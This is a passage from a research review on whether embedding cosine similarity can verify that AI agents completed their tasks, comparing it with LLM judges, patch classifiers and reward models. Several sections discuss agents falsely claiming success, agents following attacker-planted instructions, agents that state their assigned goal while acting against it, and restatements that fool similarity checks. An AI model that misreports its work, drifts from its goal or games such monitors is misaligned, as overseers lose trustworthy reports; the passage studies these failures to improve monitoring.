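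*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared several automatic methods with human labels on answers to 300 factual questions. LLM judges generally did well. Embedding similarity also did well when its threshold suited the data, but its results depended heavily on that threshold. The paper also surveyed 67 papers on models' confidence in their answers. Of the 61 that judged correctness automatically, only 14 compared the verdicts with human ones.

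Long invented answers can also resemble a reference. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked models what they knew about particular people and software tools. They recorded each answer's cosine similarity to a reference description but relied on an LLM judge to assess the answers, because fluent inventions raised the similarity score.

### Comparing several answers to the same question

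Embeddings can also help find errors without a reference answer. *CheckEmbed* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) asks a model the same question several times, embeds each full answer and computes the cosine for every pair of answers. High cosines mean the model is answering consistently. The method works to the extent that a model guesses differently each time when it doesn't know the answer.

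On WikiBio, the rank correlation between this consistency measure and human ratings of accuracy was 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the encoder. GPT-4o as a judge reached 0.39. A method that compares individual sentences with an entailment model reached 0.74, but Besta and colleagues report that their measure runs more than 30 times faster.

This is a good result for embeddings, but consistent answers can still be wrong. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times, its answers will agree perfectly. Small errors in a long text can also have little effect on the score. When Besta and colleagues had GPT-4o put between one and ten deliberate mistakes into summaries of legal documents, the scores became clearly different only beyond about five mistakes, though one was enough in scientific descriptions.

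The method is also harder to use with agents than with chatbots. Accuracy on WikiBio levelled off at about eight answers, and running an agent eight times costs eight times as much. If the task is to issue a refund, the extra runs need a test environment so that they don't issue real refunds. A low score may also be misleading when a task has many good solutions, since eight correct runs could produce different outputs.

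### Expert judgements of open-ended answers

Many tasks have no single right answer. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) examines whether automatic measures can detect when two texts express the same ideas. The texts were comments, averaging about 140 words, that teachers and language models wrote on pupils' mathematical reasoning and essays. Experienced teachers read three comments on the same lesson or essay and chose the one whose content differed most. They made 640 such choices for mathematics and 458 for essays.

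Nam and colleagues tested 16 encoders, word overlap, topic models and LLM judges on the same choices. They used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for none, to measure how far each method's predictions were from the teachers' choices.

| Method | Mathematics | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three comments | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Cosine, OpenAI's ada encoder | 0.650 | 0.482 |
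| Cosine, GPT-2 XL | 0.653 | 0.481 |
| Best topic model | 0.619 | 0.476 |
| GPT-4.1 as LLM judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The cosine looks no better than guessing in mathematics, but the method of comparison puts it at a disadvantage. To turn cosines into a prediction, Nam and colleagues give comment C this probability of being the odd one out:

P(C) = 1 − (s_AC + s_BC) / (s_AB + s_AC + s_BC)

Suppose the teachers all choose C, and the cosine is 0.9 for A and B but 0.7 for the other two pairs. The cosines correctly single out C, but the formula gives it a probability of only 0.39, so the Hellinger distance is 0.61. An encoder that was right every time with cosines like these would still look worse than GPT-4.1, which outputs only its choice. Counting how often the cosines single out the teachers' choice would be fairer.

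In another experiment that avoids this problem, Nam and colleagues took the two mathematics comments with the lowest average similarity and rewrote them in a more formal style without changing their content. Similarity scores from five encoders rose by 17% to 82%, while those from two LLM judges changed by 5% or less. Two comments are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but style can evidently change the cosine a lot even when the ideas stay the same.

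Newer encoders may also do better than the ones in this test. In *SEFORA* (2026), which compares teachers' feedback on essays, scores from two older encoders correlated below 0.3 with human ratings of similarity. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only after the researchers prefixed each comment with a phrase describing the text. They still considered this too low for reliable evaluation.

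GPT-4.1 was also far from perfect. In mathematics, it agreed with the majority of teachers on 71% of the choices they rated easy and 44% of those they rated hard, compared with 33% for guessing. Nam and colleagues recommend using it to decide which texts people should read, not to replace human readers.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

In several 2026 studies, how well newer judges agree with people depends on what is being judged. Agreement is high for factual answers with clear criteria. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on little-known facts, and its judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, gave the same verdict as human annotators on 90–93% of answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the small open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with people on 91%. In 25 of its 26 disagreements, it failed to credit a correct answer.

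*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar pattern with legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong. If a judge this strict checked an agent's output, it would create extra work for human reviewers but let few errors through.

Other judges are too generous. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave a chatbot's answers to students' questions about university policy an average of 1.44 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2, while people gave them 1.24. Cohen's kappa was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that judges often scored people's flawed mathematical solutions too high if the approach looked plausible. In two of the examples, the judge identified the student's main error and still gave too high a score.

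Small judges can be much weaker. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the correlation with human ratings was 0.28 for Llama 3 8B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. Both gave higher marks than people did.

Giving the judge a reference answer changes which mistakes it makes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges with one tend to reject correct answers that the reference leaves out. A wrong reference can also mislead the judge. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges deliberately false solutions to physics problems, and the judges sometimes gave almost no marks to correct student answers that didn't match them.

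Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors by one judging model on health questions. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Agreement figures can also overstate a judge's accuracy when people disagree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) studied ratings of code summaries and commit messages, and found that merging several people's ratings into one label often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass humans. Anyone testing a judge should therefore keep the individual ratings and look separately at the cases where people agreed.

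These results suggest that an LLM judge tests correctness better than the cosine does, if it has something to check the answer against. A judge given the passage about Zilpo Road can check the highway's number against it. For the login bug, the judge would need the code and the intended session length. If it is given only the task and the agent's report that the timeout now works, it has little more evidence of correctness than the encoder had.

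## Can the score separate finished work from unfinished or off-task work?

An agent that returns its task description word for word has done no work. But if the check embeds both texts in the same way, their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, so no threshold can flag the output. A correct code change may share few words with the request.

The score also can't separate true claims of success from false ones. Suppose a user asks two agents to "fix the login timeout bug and add a test", and both report "I have fixed the login timeout bug and added a test." One agent did the work and the other changed nothing. The reports are identical, so no encoder can tell them apart, and neither can an LLM judge that doesn't see the code.

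The table below adds this claim to the five outputs for the login bug. The word overlaps are calculated from the wording, but the ranks extend the earlier predictions and have not been measured.

| Output | Complete? | Token Jaccard with the task | Predicted rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | No | 0.75 | 1 |
| Claim of success | Only if it is true | 0.54 | 2 |
| Plan | No | 0.39 | 3 |
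| Working fix (main line: `session_length = 30 * 60`) | Yes | 0 for this line | 4 or 5 |
| Wrong fix (main line: `session_length = 30 * 1000`) | No | 0 for this line | 4 or 5 |
| Lentil soup recipe | No | Near 0 | 6 |

If these ranks are right, the original five outputs give an AUROC of 1 for relevance, because the soup scores below everything else. For completion, the working fix scores above the soup and perhaps the wrong fix, but below the restatement and the plan. It scores higher than one or two of the four other outputs, so the AUROC is 0.25 or 0.5. Someone who ran several agents and kept the highest-scoring output would keep the restatement.

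### Texts that repeat the request

Research on search gives some experimental support for this prediction. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested whether search models score a passage that answers a question higher than one that merely repeats its words. They used 250 questions, each asking for one fact about a named person or thing, and built two documents for each question. The first repeated the name twice, then added a sentence that mentioned it without giving the answer. The second contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it.

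One question was who published the game Assassin's Creed Unity. The first document repeated the game's title and described its reviews as mixed. The second was a text about a town in Nigeria, with a statement in the middle that Ubisoft had published the game.

The eight models gave the document with the answer the higher score in only 0.4% to 8% of pairs. ReasonIR-8B, by far the largest model, did best. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a plausible wrong answer to the document without the answer, every model scored it higher in every pair. The altered document is a little like an agent's false claim of success, which names everything in the request and adds an untrue statement.

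The test puts the right answer at several disadvantages at once. In separate tests, the models favoured short documents, repeated names, exact matches ("US" with "US" over "US" with "United States") and answers near the start. When the two documents differed only in their first sentence, most models tended to score the one with the answer higher. So the models can detect an answer, but these biases easily outweigh its effect on the score. The scores were also dot products, which depend on the lengths of the embeddings as well as the angle between them, so cosine similarity might give somewhat different rates.

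### Bug reports and patches

In software repair, a bug report and a patch are a much closer match to a task and its output. The report describes what is wrong, and the patch is a proposed change to the code. In *Is this Change the Answer to that Problem?*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to predict whether a patch is correct by comparing the bug report with a short description of the patch.

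They first checked whether developers' descriptions of their patches were related to the bug reports. Using BERT embeddings, they found that the descriptions were closer to the right bug report than to a random one. This tests relevance, since the random reports concerned other bugs.

Quatrain is a network trained to predict whether a patch is correct, using patches that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. It starts from BERT's vectors, processes each text further, weights the words of the bug report by their connection to the patch description, and then computes a cosine. The result therefore shows what a cosine can do after training on labelled examples, which an ordinary similarity check lacks.

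Quatrain's AUROC was 0.886 on test data with 1,591 correct patches and 7,544 incorrect ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 74% of the correct patches and rejected 87% of the incorrect ones. Because most of the patches were incorrect, only 55% of those it accepted were correct.

Tian and colleagues also took 1,073 developer-written patches that Quatrain had accepted and paired each with a random bug report. Quatrain then rejected 22% of the patches, which Tian and colleagues reasonably take as evidence that the network uses the relation between the bug report and the patch description. But it still accepted the other 78% with the wrong bug report, so much of its classification must depend on the patch description alone.

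One reason may be how the descriptions were written. Most correct patches came from developers, who described them in their own words, while software wrote the descriptions for patches produced by repair tools. A network could partly learn to tell the two styles apart. When software wrote all the descriptions, the AUROC fell to 0.774. Software-written descriptions may also be less informative, so style may not explain the whole drop.

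Quatrain nevertheless did better than PATCH-SIM, a method that runs the program before and after the patch and compares its behaviour. On the 3,546 patches that PATCH-SIM could process, Quatrain had an AUROC of 0.79 and PATCH-SIM 0.58, though only 78 of those patches were correct. Text can therefore be useful evidence about a patch, at least when the network has been trained on thousands of similar patches.

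Measured performance depends heavily on how the examples are split into training and test sets. Tian and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier on embeddings of the bug report and the patch. Its AUROC was 0.978 when patches for the same bug could appear in both sets, and 0.780 when they could not. Anyone who trains a completion check on an agent's past work should likewise keep all attempts at the same task in the same set.

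### One task, many valid runs

A task description usually leaves the agent free to choose how to do the work. Suppose the task is to pay a friend back for dinner. One agent finds the bill in an email and then looks up the friend's account, while a second does these in the opposite order. Both then send $20. A third agent copies the first agent's steps but stops before the payment. Only the third agent failed, although its log differs from the first agent's by one line and the second agent's log differs by more.

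El Hamraoui and colleagues formalise this idea. They describe a run τ by its trace X(τ), which lists what the agent read from outside systems and what it changed in them. A task T has a set G(T) of valid traces, and a run succeeds if

X(τ) ≡ X⁽ʲ⁾ for at least one X⁽ʲ⁾ in G(T)

The symbol ≡ means that the traces are equivalent. They may differ in the order of lookups and the choice of tools, but they must end in the same state. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as email and payments, measures essentially this.

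Drift begins at the first step after which the run no longer matches any valid trace. El Hamraoui and colleagues point out that an agent may briefly return to on-task steps after drift begins. For example, an agent following instructions planted by an attacker may look up an account that the user's task also required. A similarity check on each step might give the lookup a high score, even though the agent is still working for the attacker.

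Checking the final state also has limits. The incorrect patches in the study of bug reports had all passed the software's own tests. Those tests covered only part of what the program should do, so passing them didn't prove the bug was fixed.

Researchers could test the similarity check directly on a benchmark like AppWorld. They could run an agent many times on each task, embed the task description and the agent's final message, and see whether completed runs score higher than failed runs on the same task. None of the studies discussed here did this, so none directly measured how well the score detects whether a language-model agent has completed its task.

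### Agents that state the right goal and don't follow it

An agent can write on-task messages while doing off-task work. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using agents that managed a simulated investment fund and could buy and sell stocks each quarter. Each agent's standing instructions, or system prompt, were to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. The agent then received messages urging it to do the opposite, such as emails from stakeholders worried about pollution.

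The researchers measured drift by the agent's holdings, not by its messages:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

Here "aligned" is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, and "misaligned" is the money in stocks that suit the opposite one. If the agent has $8 million of a $10 million budget in high-growth stocks and $2 million in low-emission ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Drift is 0 when all the money follows the goal and 1 when none does.

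The agents used eight model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, most of them current in late 2025. Over 30 steps of pressure, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably. The newer models did worse when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps.

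In some runs, the agents' messages were in line with the goal, but drift stayed above zero. This happened often with an earlier prompt, which didn't say clearly whether the agent should sell stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues blame that ambiguity. Adding a sentence about existing holdings removed GPT-5-mini's drift but made less difference to most of the other models.

Even with the clearer prompt, an agent could state the right goal and still not act on it. In another experiment, the agent had to reduce emissions first and switch to maximising profit once the fund had reached a target. Shortly after the switch, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now the only objective. It ranked the available stocks by expected growth and named two low-emission holdings that it ought to sell, but it kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

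Menon and colleagues did not compute similarity scores. Judging from the transcripts, though, Qwen3-235B's message would probably score high and pass a similarity check, because it states the right goal and discusses the same things as its instructions.

A similarity check could also miss an agent that openly pursues the wrong goal. In one run, GPT-4o-mini was still recommending low-emission stocks after its goal had switched to profit. The prompt described both phases at length, so this message matched part of it well. The current phase depended on the fund's emissions, which the prompt required the agent to track itself, so comparing the message with the prompt couldn't show whether it was on task.

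Even when the agent has a single goal, the whole prompt is a poor standard for comparison. The profit prompt and the emissions prompt share most of their sentences, and each mentions the other goal to rule it out. A drifting agent's messages would stay on the prompt's subject, and the audited drift guard passed reversals of much shorter instructions. Comparing messages with only the sentence that states the goal might work better. For example, when GPT-4o-mini gave in to the pressure, it wrote about environmental backlash and a move towards sustainability.

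In a second simulation, an agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Each insured patient was paired with each uninsured patient, and drift was the share of these pairs in the wrong order. A printout of the queue contains the same words whether drift is 0 or 1, so its token Jaccard similarity with the instructions can't change. Encoders take some account of word order, but to detect drift they would have to connect each patient's position with the rule in the prompt.

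### Cosine as a reward in training

Reinforcement learning is a method in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Someone has to define the reward, and for many tasks this is difficult. One shortcut is to reward the agent for reaching a situation whose embedding is close to that of the goal. For a situation s and a goal g, with E as the encoder, the reward is

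r(s) = cos(E(s), E(g))

The situation is often an image. The encoder must then place images and text in the same space, as the widely used encoder CLIP does. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method is appealing because it gives the agent feedback at every step instead of only on success, which helps the agent explore complicated environments such as Minecraft.

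In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used a version that compares two texts, much as the similarity check does. A language model suggests goals, such as chopping a tree, and a program writes a caption of what the agent has just done. The agent's reward is the cosine similarity between the caption and the goal if it exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Agents trained this way usually did as well as or better than others on later tasks in a simplified version of Crafter, a Minecraft-like game, and in a simulated household.

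In most of those experiments, the captions came from the simulator's record of what happened, so an agent could not earn a reward by writing that it had chopped the tree. Someone checking a language-model agent could do the same by having software describe the recorded changes, such as which files were edited and which payments went through, and embedding that description instead of the agent's report. This would not make the encoder better at distinguishing half-finished tasks from finished ones.

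Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examine this weakness in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They took recordings of agents that had followed an instruction and created mismatches by playing recordings backwards, negating instructions, putting two steps in the wrong order, or keeping only the first of two required steps. The mismatched pairs still received high similarity scores. In their example, an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine might earn a reward as soon as it picks up the tool.

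They then trained agents with different rewards in three games where success is rare.

| Reward in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With a bonus for exploring | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With similarity of the current image | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With similarity of recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

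Agents with a similarity reward did 41–49% worse on average than those with the exploration bonus. They also did worse than agents with no extra reward, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was tiny. In that game, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues used an artificial reward whose errors they could control to compare false positives, meaning rewards for the wrong behaviour, with missing rewards. Scattering small undeserved rewards over part of the map lowered the final results more than removing deserved rewards did.

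Huang and colleagues' remedy gives a reward once, and only when the similarity exceeds a high threshold set from correct examples. The reward is 1 minus the share of recent play in which the instruction seemed fulfilled, so a success receives 0.7 if that share is 30%, but only 0.05 if it is 95%. The remedy raised average results by 67% for one similarity reward and 22% for the other, but lowered them by 12–15% in Crafter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such difficult games may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

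Training tests the score more harshly than monitoring does, because an agent that learns from the score will find and repeat whatever raises it. Monitoring alone doesn't create this pressure, but an operator who reruns an agent until its output passes creates a weaker form of it, which would favour restatements of the task and claims of success.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) made the closest comparison of the cosine with other ways of judging progress, in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They trained agents on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the adventure game NetHack and simulated robotics, using four kinds of reward obtained from language models. The cosine between situation and goal gave the worst results overall. The best method was to ask a model which of two situations showed more progress towards the goal, and train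 a reward on its answers. However, the embeddings came from general-purpose models, and encoders trained for similarity might have done better. The study is also only indirect evidence of how well the cosine detects completion, because it measured how well agents learned from each reward.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported more favourable results. CLIP's cosine similarity correlated strongly with the true reward, and agents learned most of the tasks tested. Larger versions of CLIP worked better, and agents learned some movements of a simulated human body only with the largest. In such tasks an image can show directly whether the agent has succeeded, but a report that a bank account is closed doesn't give the encoder equivalent evidence.

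Comparing the goal with alternatives can also help. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) converts the cosines for all the goals in a set into probabilities:

p(g) = exp(cos(s, g)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(s, g′)/τ)

The sum covers every goal g′ in the set, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if p(g) exceeds a threshold. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the cosines are 0.30 for the assigned goal and 0.28 and 0.25 for two others. The assigned goal then gets a probability of about 0.88, although its cosine is low and barely above the next one. Comparing goals this way resembles ranking an essay's prompt against other prompts. It could detect when an agent is doing a different known task, but an unfinished attempt at the right task may still match that task best.

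Another approach is to train the encoder on the order of events. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) reports that rewards from an earlier encoder, R3M, didn't separate actions that matched an instruction from those that didn't. An encoder trained on ordered video gave opposite rewards to opposite actions and identified where the requested action began and ended. The evidence is example videos, not error rates.

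More recent work may use a model to judge directly whether the robot has succeeded, instead of computing a cosine similarity. *VLAW* (2026) does this with a small vision-language model that takes 16 frames of each attempt as input. The model's simple yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures, so the researchers count an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the false positives on 40 attempts that they labelled by hand.

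## Why does the same score mean different things under different encoders?

A cosine of 0.8 can mean that two texts say nearly the same thing or that they have little in common, depending on the encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Pairs that scored about 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 under three of the encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2, but only 0.19 to 0.21 under e5-base-v2 and gte-base.

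| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.813 | 17.5% |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.861 | 26.1% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.819 | 26.9% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.859 | 41.8% |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.864 | 82.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% |

People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The first three encoders in the table come fairly close to that share, while e5-base-v2 and gte-base score more than three times as many pairs that high. Yet e5-base-v2 ranks the pairs best and all-mpnet-base-v2 ranks them worst, so we can learn little about how well an encoder ranks texts from how high its scores are.

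### A component that all texts share

The usual reason for high scores is anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a few directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured it in the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 by averaging the cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words. This average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but it was above 0 in almost every layer of all three models. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last.

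These vectors represented single words and came from models that weren't trained to measure similarity. But the study also introduced the useful practice of comparing a cosine with the average for random pairs. For example, if one word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, but two random words average 0.99, then the word's vectors are less similar to each other than those of random words, even though 0.95 looks high.

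A little algebra shows how crowding raises the score. Take two vectors u and v of length 1 with cosine s. Add to both the same vector c, which has length a and is at right angles to u and v. The dot product of the new vectors is u·v + c·c = s + a², and each has length √(1 + a²). Their cosine is therefore

cos(u + c, v + c) = (s + a²) / (1 + a²)

With a = 3, unrelated texts (s = 0) score 0.90 and related ones (s = 0.6) score 0.96. The difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06, but any two pairs keep their order because the fraction always rises with s. Search results and AUROC therefore stay the same. A threshold of 0.5, however, would now pass every output. It would have to be raised to 0.95 to pass the same outputs as before.

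Under this formula, the score rises by a²(1 − s)/(1 + a²), so it rises most for unrelated texts and not at all for identical ones. Tacheny's results follow this pattern. Two encoders' cosines for the same pair differed by 0.33 on average when people considered the sentences unrelated, but by only 0.08 when the sentences were near-paraphrases.

If m is the average score of unrelated texts, the original cosine can be recovered as

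s = (score − m) / (1 − m)

For an encoder with m = 0.70, a score of 0.88 corresponds to a similarity of 0.6 after the shared component is removed. This is only a rough guide for real encoders, because the amount of the shared component varies between embeddings.

### What the makers of encoders say

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) warns on the page for its encoder *bge-base-en* (2023) that the encoder's scores lie roughly between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 doesn't mean that two sentences are similar. BAAI advises users to rely on the order of the scores and to choose any threshold from the scores on their own data.

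According to the model page *e5 large*, E5's scores range from about 0.7 to 1.0, which is "known and expected behavior". In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user named GiliGold reported a score of 0.75 between a sentence about record company profits and one about painting a canvas, and 0.79 between the words "armadillo" and "read". With this encoder, the lentil soup recipe would probably score about 0.7 against the request to fix the login bug, and a threshold of 0.5 would never flag anything.

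Both groups of developers blame the temperature of 0.01 they used in contrastive training. In a discussion titled *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, an E5 developer contrasts this with the default of 0.05 in sentence-transformers, a popular library for training encoders.

The training loss depends only on the differences between cosines, each divided by the temperature. Suppose a matched pair scores 0.88 and 1,000 negatives each score 0.70. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss is ln(1 + 1,000e^−3.6), or about 3.3, so training keeps pushing the negatives away. At 0.01, it is ln(1 + 1,000e^−18), or about 0.00002, so pushing them further away barely reduces the loss. A low temperature therefore lets unrelated texts keep high scores, though it doesn't force them to score high. The high scores probably arise because encoders usually start out as language models whose embeddings already point in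 similar directions.

Several later encoders give lower scores to unrelated texts. BAAI recommends version 1.5 of its encoder for its "more reasonable similarity distribution", although it still scored 41.8% of the rated sentence pairs at 0.8 or higher. Qwen (2025) gives no usual range for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, but in its example with two questions and two answers, the matching pairs score 0.76 and 0.60 and the mismatched pairs score about 0.14.

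Much of the public evidence on commercial encoders comes from users. A post on Voyage AI's forum, *VoyageAI Embeddings seem to be very similar for dis-similar documents*, compares one question about an Apple conference call with six short documents, only one of which answers it.

| Encoder | Document with the answer | Five unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|
| voyage-2 | 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.79 | −0.02 to 0.15 |

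Both encoders ranked the right document first, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject all five unrelated documents with OpenAI's encoder and none with Voyage's.

Scores can also change a lot between two encoders from the same company. In *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*, the developer of a tutoring chatbot compares three students' requests with the text of an exercise on prime factors. OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002 scored them 0.77 to 0.79, while text-embedding-3-small scored them 0.20 to 0.25. The developer lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.2. The order of the requests also changed, which a shared component can't explain. However, the older encoder barely distinguished the requests, since its three scores differed by less than 0.02.

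### When a few dimensions change the order

Adding a vector to every embedding preserves the order of pairs only if the vector is the same for all texts. The order can change if one entry of the embedding is large and varies from text to text.

Suppose the first two entries of an embedding encode the subject and the third encodes something irrelevant, such as punctuation. The task has the embedding (1, 0, 5), an output on the right subject has (1, 0, 1), and an output on the wrong subject has (0, 1, 5). If we compare only the first two entries, the right output has a cosine of 1 with the task and the wrong one has 0. With all three entries, the right output scores 0.83 and the wrong one 0.96, so any threshold low enough to include the right output also includes the wrong one.

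Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a real embedding can depend this heavily on one entry. They studied word vectors from four language models. Because the cosine is a sum with one term per entry, they calculated how much each of the 768 entries contributed. In two late layers of XLNet, a single entry supplied about 99% of the average cosine between random words.

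A large entry that is the same in every vector could produce that result without changing how pairs rank. To check, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the entry that contributed most, recomputed the cosines and measured how well the new values predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, and 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer. For word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, they explained 99.8%. So in these layers of XLNet and BERT, which words looked similar depended largely on a single entry.

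The dominant entries mostly reflected trivial features, such as whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting these entries to zero barely changed the words the models predicted.

### Nineteen encoders compared

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, extended this work to embeddings of whole sentences, including those from encoders used for similarity. The study compared 19 encoders, with 22 million to seven billion parameters, using 19 similarity measures. The seven datasets contained pairs of short texts that people had rated for similarity or labelled as paraphrases or as following from each other. None of the datasets paired a task with an agent's output.

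Parupudi's diagnostic needs no labels. It takes the embeddings of many texts, computes the variance of each entry across the texts, and divides the largest variance by the total:

dominance = maxᵢ Var(xᵢ) / Σ Var(xᵢ)

If all 768 entries of an embedding varied equally, the encoder's dominance would be 0.0013. Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if its dominance exceeds 0.01. By that threshold, nine encoders are crowded and ten are well spread.

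| Encoder | Trained for similarity? | Average cosine of random pairs | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | Yes | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| BGE-large | Yes | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.41 | 0.026 |
| Multilingual BERT | No | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.57 | 0.150 |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 0.411 |

E5-large has a higher average cosine for random pairs than Qwen2.5-7B, but its dominance is 75 times lower. Its high scores come from something its embeddings share, not from one highly variable entry. An operator can therefore use the average cosine of random pairs to spot when a fixed threshold may be unreliable, but dominance is the better sign that the ranking may be wrong.

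The best alternative to the cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on the well-spread encoders, but by an average of 0.055 on the crowded ones. On the crowded encoders, a simple measure that replaces each entry with its rank within the embedding and then correlates the ranks gained 0.053. Using ranks limits the influence of very large entries. For example, the embedding (180, 0.3, −0.1) has the ranks 3, 2 and 1, and would have the same ranks if the 180 were 90.

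Across the 19 encoders, dominance predicted the gain from switching away from cosine similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.86 and a linear correlation of 0.95. The linear correlation falls to 0.91 without GPT-2, the most extreme case. The average cosine similarity of random pairs predicted the gain less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69. Parupudi chose the limit of 0.01 and tested it on the same encoders, so it is only a reasonable warning level.

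To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the ten directions along which each encoder's embeddings varied most. On the crowded encoders, the cosine's correlation with human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the advantage of the other measures shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes any useful information they contain. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top directions lowered the cosine's correlation by 0.014.

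Most encoders trained for similarity produce well-spread embeddings, so for them the cosine works as well as any of the simple alternatives. The test matters more to developers who take embeddings directly from a general language model, perhaps the one that runs the agent. A better formula would not fully fix such a system, since even with the top directions removed, the crowded encoders remained far below the 0.60 that the well-spread ones reached with the plain cosine.

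Replacing the cosine with another formula also doesn't make the score more sensitive to word order. One of the datasets, PAWS, contains sentence pairs with nearly the same words in different orders. The well-spread encoders reached a correlation of only 0.24 on it, and no alternative to the cosine did better.

### A model whose cosines are arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that in one type of model, the cosine similarities between embeddings can be arbitrary even when the model's predictions are not.

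The model recommends items, such as films. A matrix X records which of the items each user has consumed, and training looks for two smaller matrices, A and B, such that

X ≈ XABᵀ

Each row of B is the embedding of one item, and each row of XA is the embedding of one user. The dot product of the two predicts how much the user will like the item. Now multiply the columns of A by any non-zero numbers, written as a diagonal matrix D, and divide the columns of B by the same numbers. The predictions don't change, because

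(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

For example, two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, and the predictions for a user at (2, 1) are 3 and 1. If we multiply the films' first entries by 3 and divide the user's first entry by 3, the predictions stay the same, but the films move to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and their cosine becomes 0.8. Rescaling the second entries this way instead gives a cosine of −0.8. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.

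Whether training leaves this freedom to rescale depends on how it penalises large numbers to prevent overfitting. One common penalty depends only on the product ABᵀ, so it is the same for every D. Another penalises XA and B separately, so rescaling changes it. Training with this second penalty has only one solution, apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. But Steck and colleagues point out that a unique cosine isn't necessarily a good measure of similarity.

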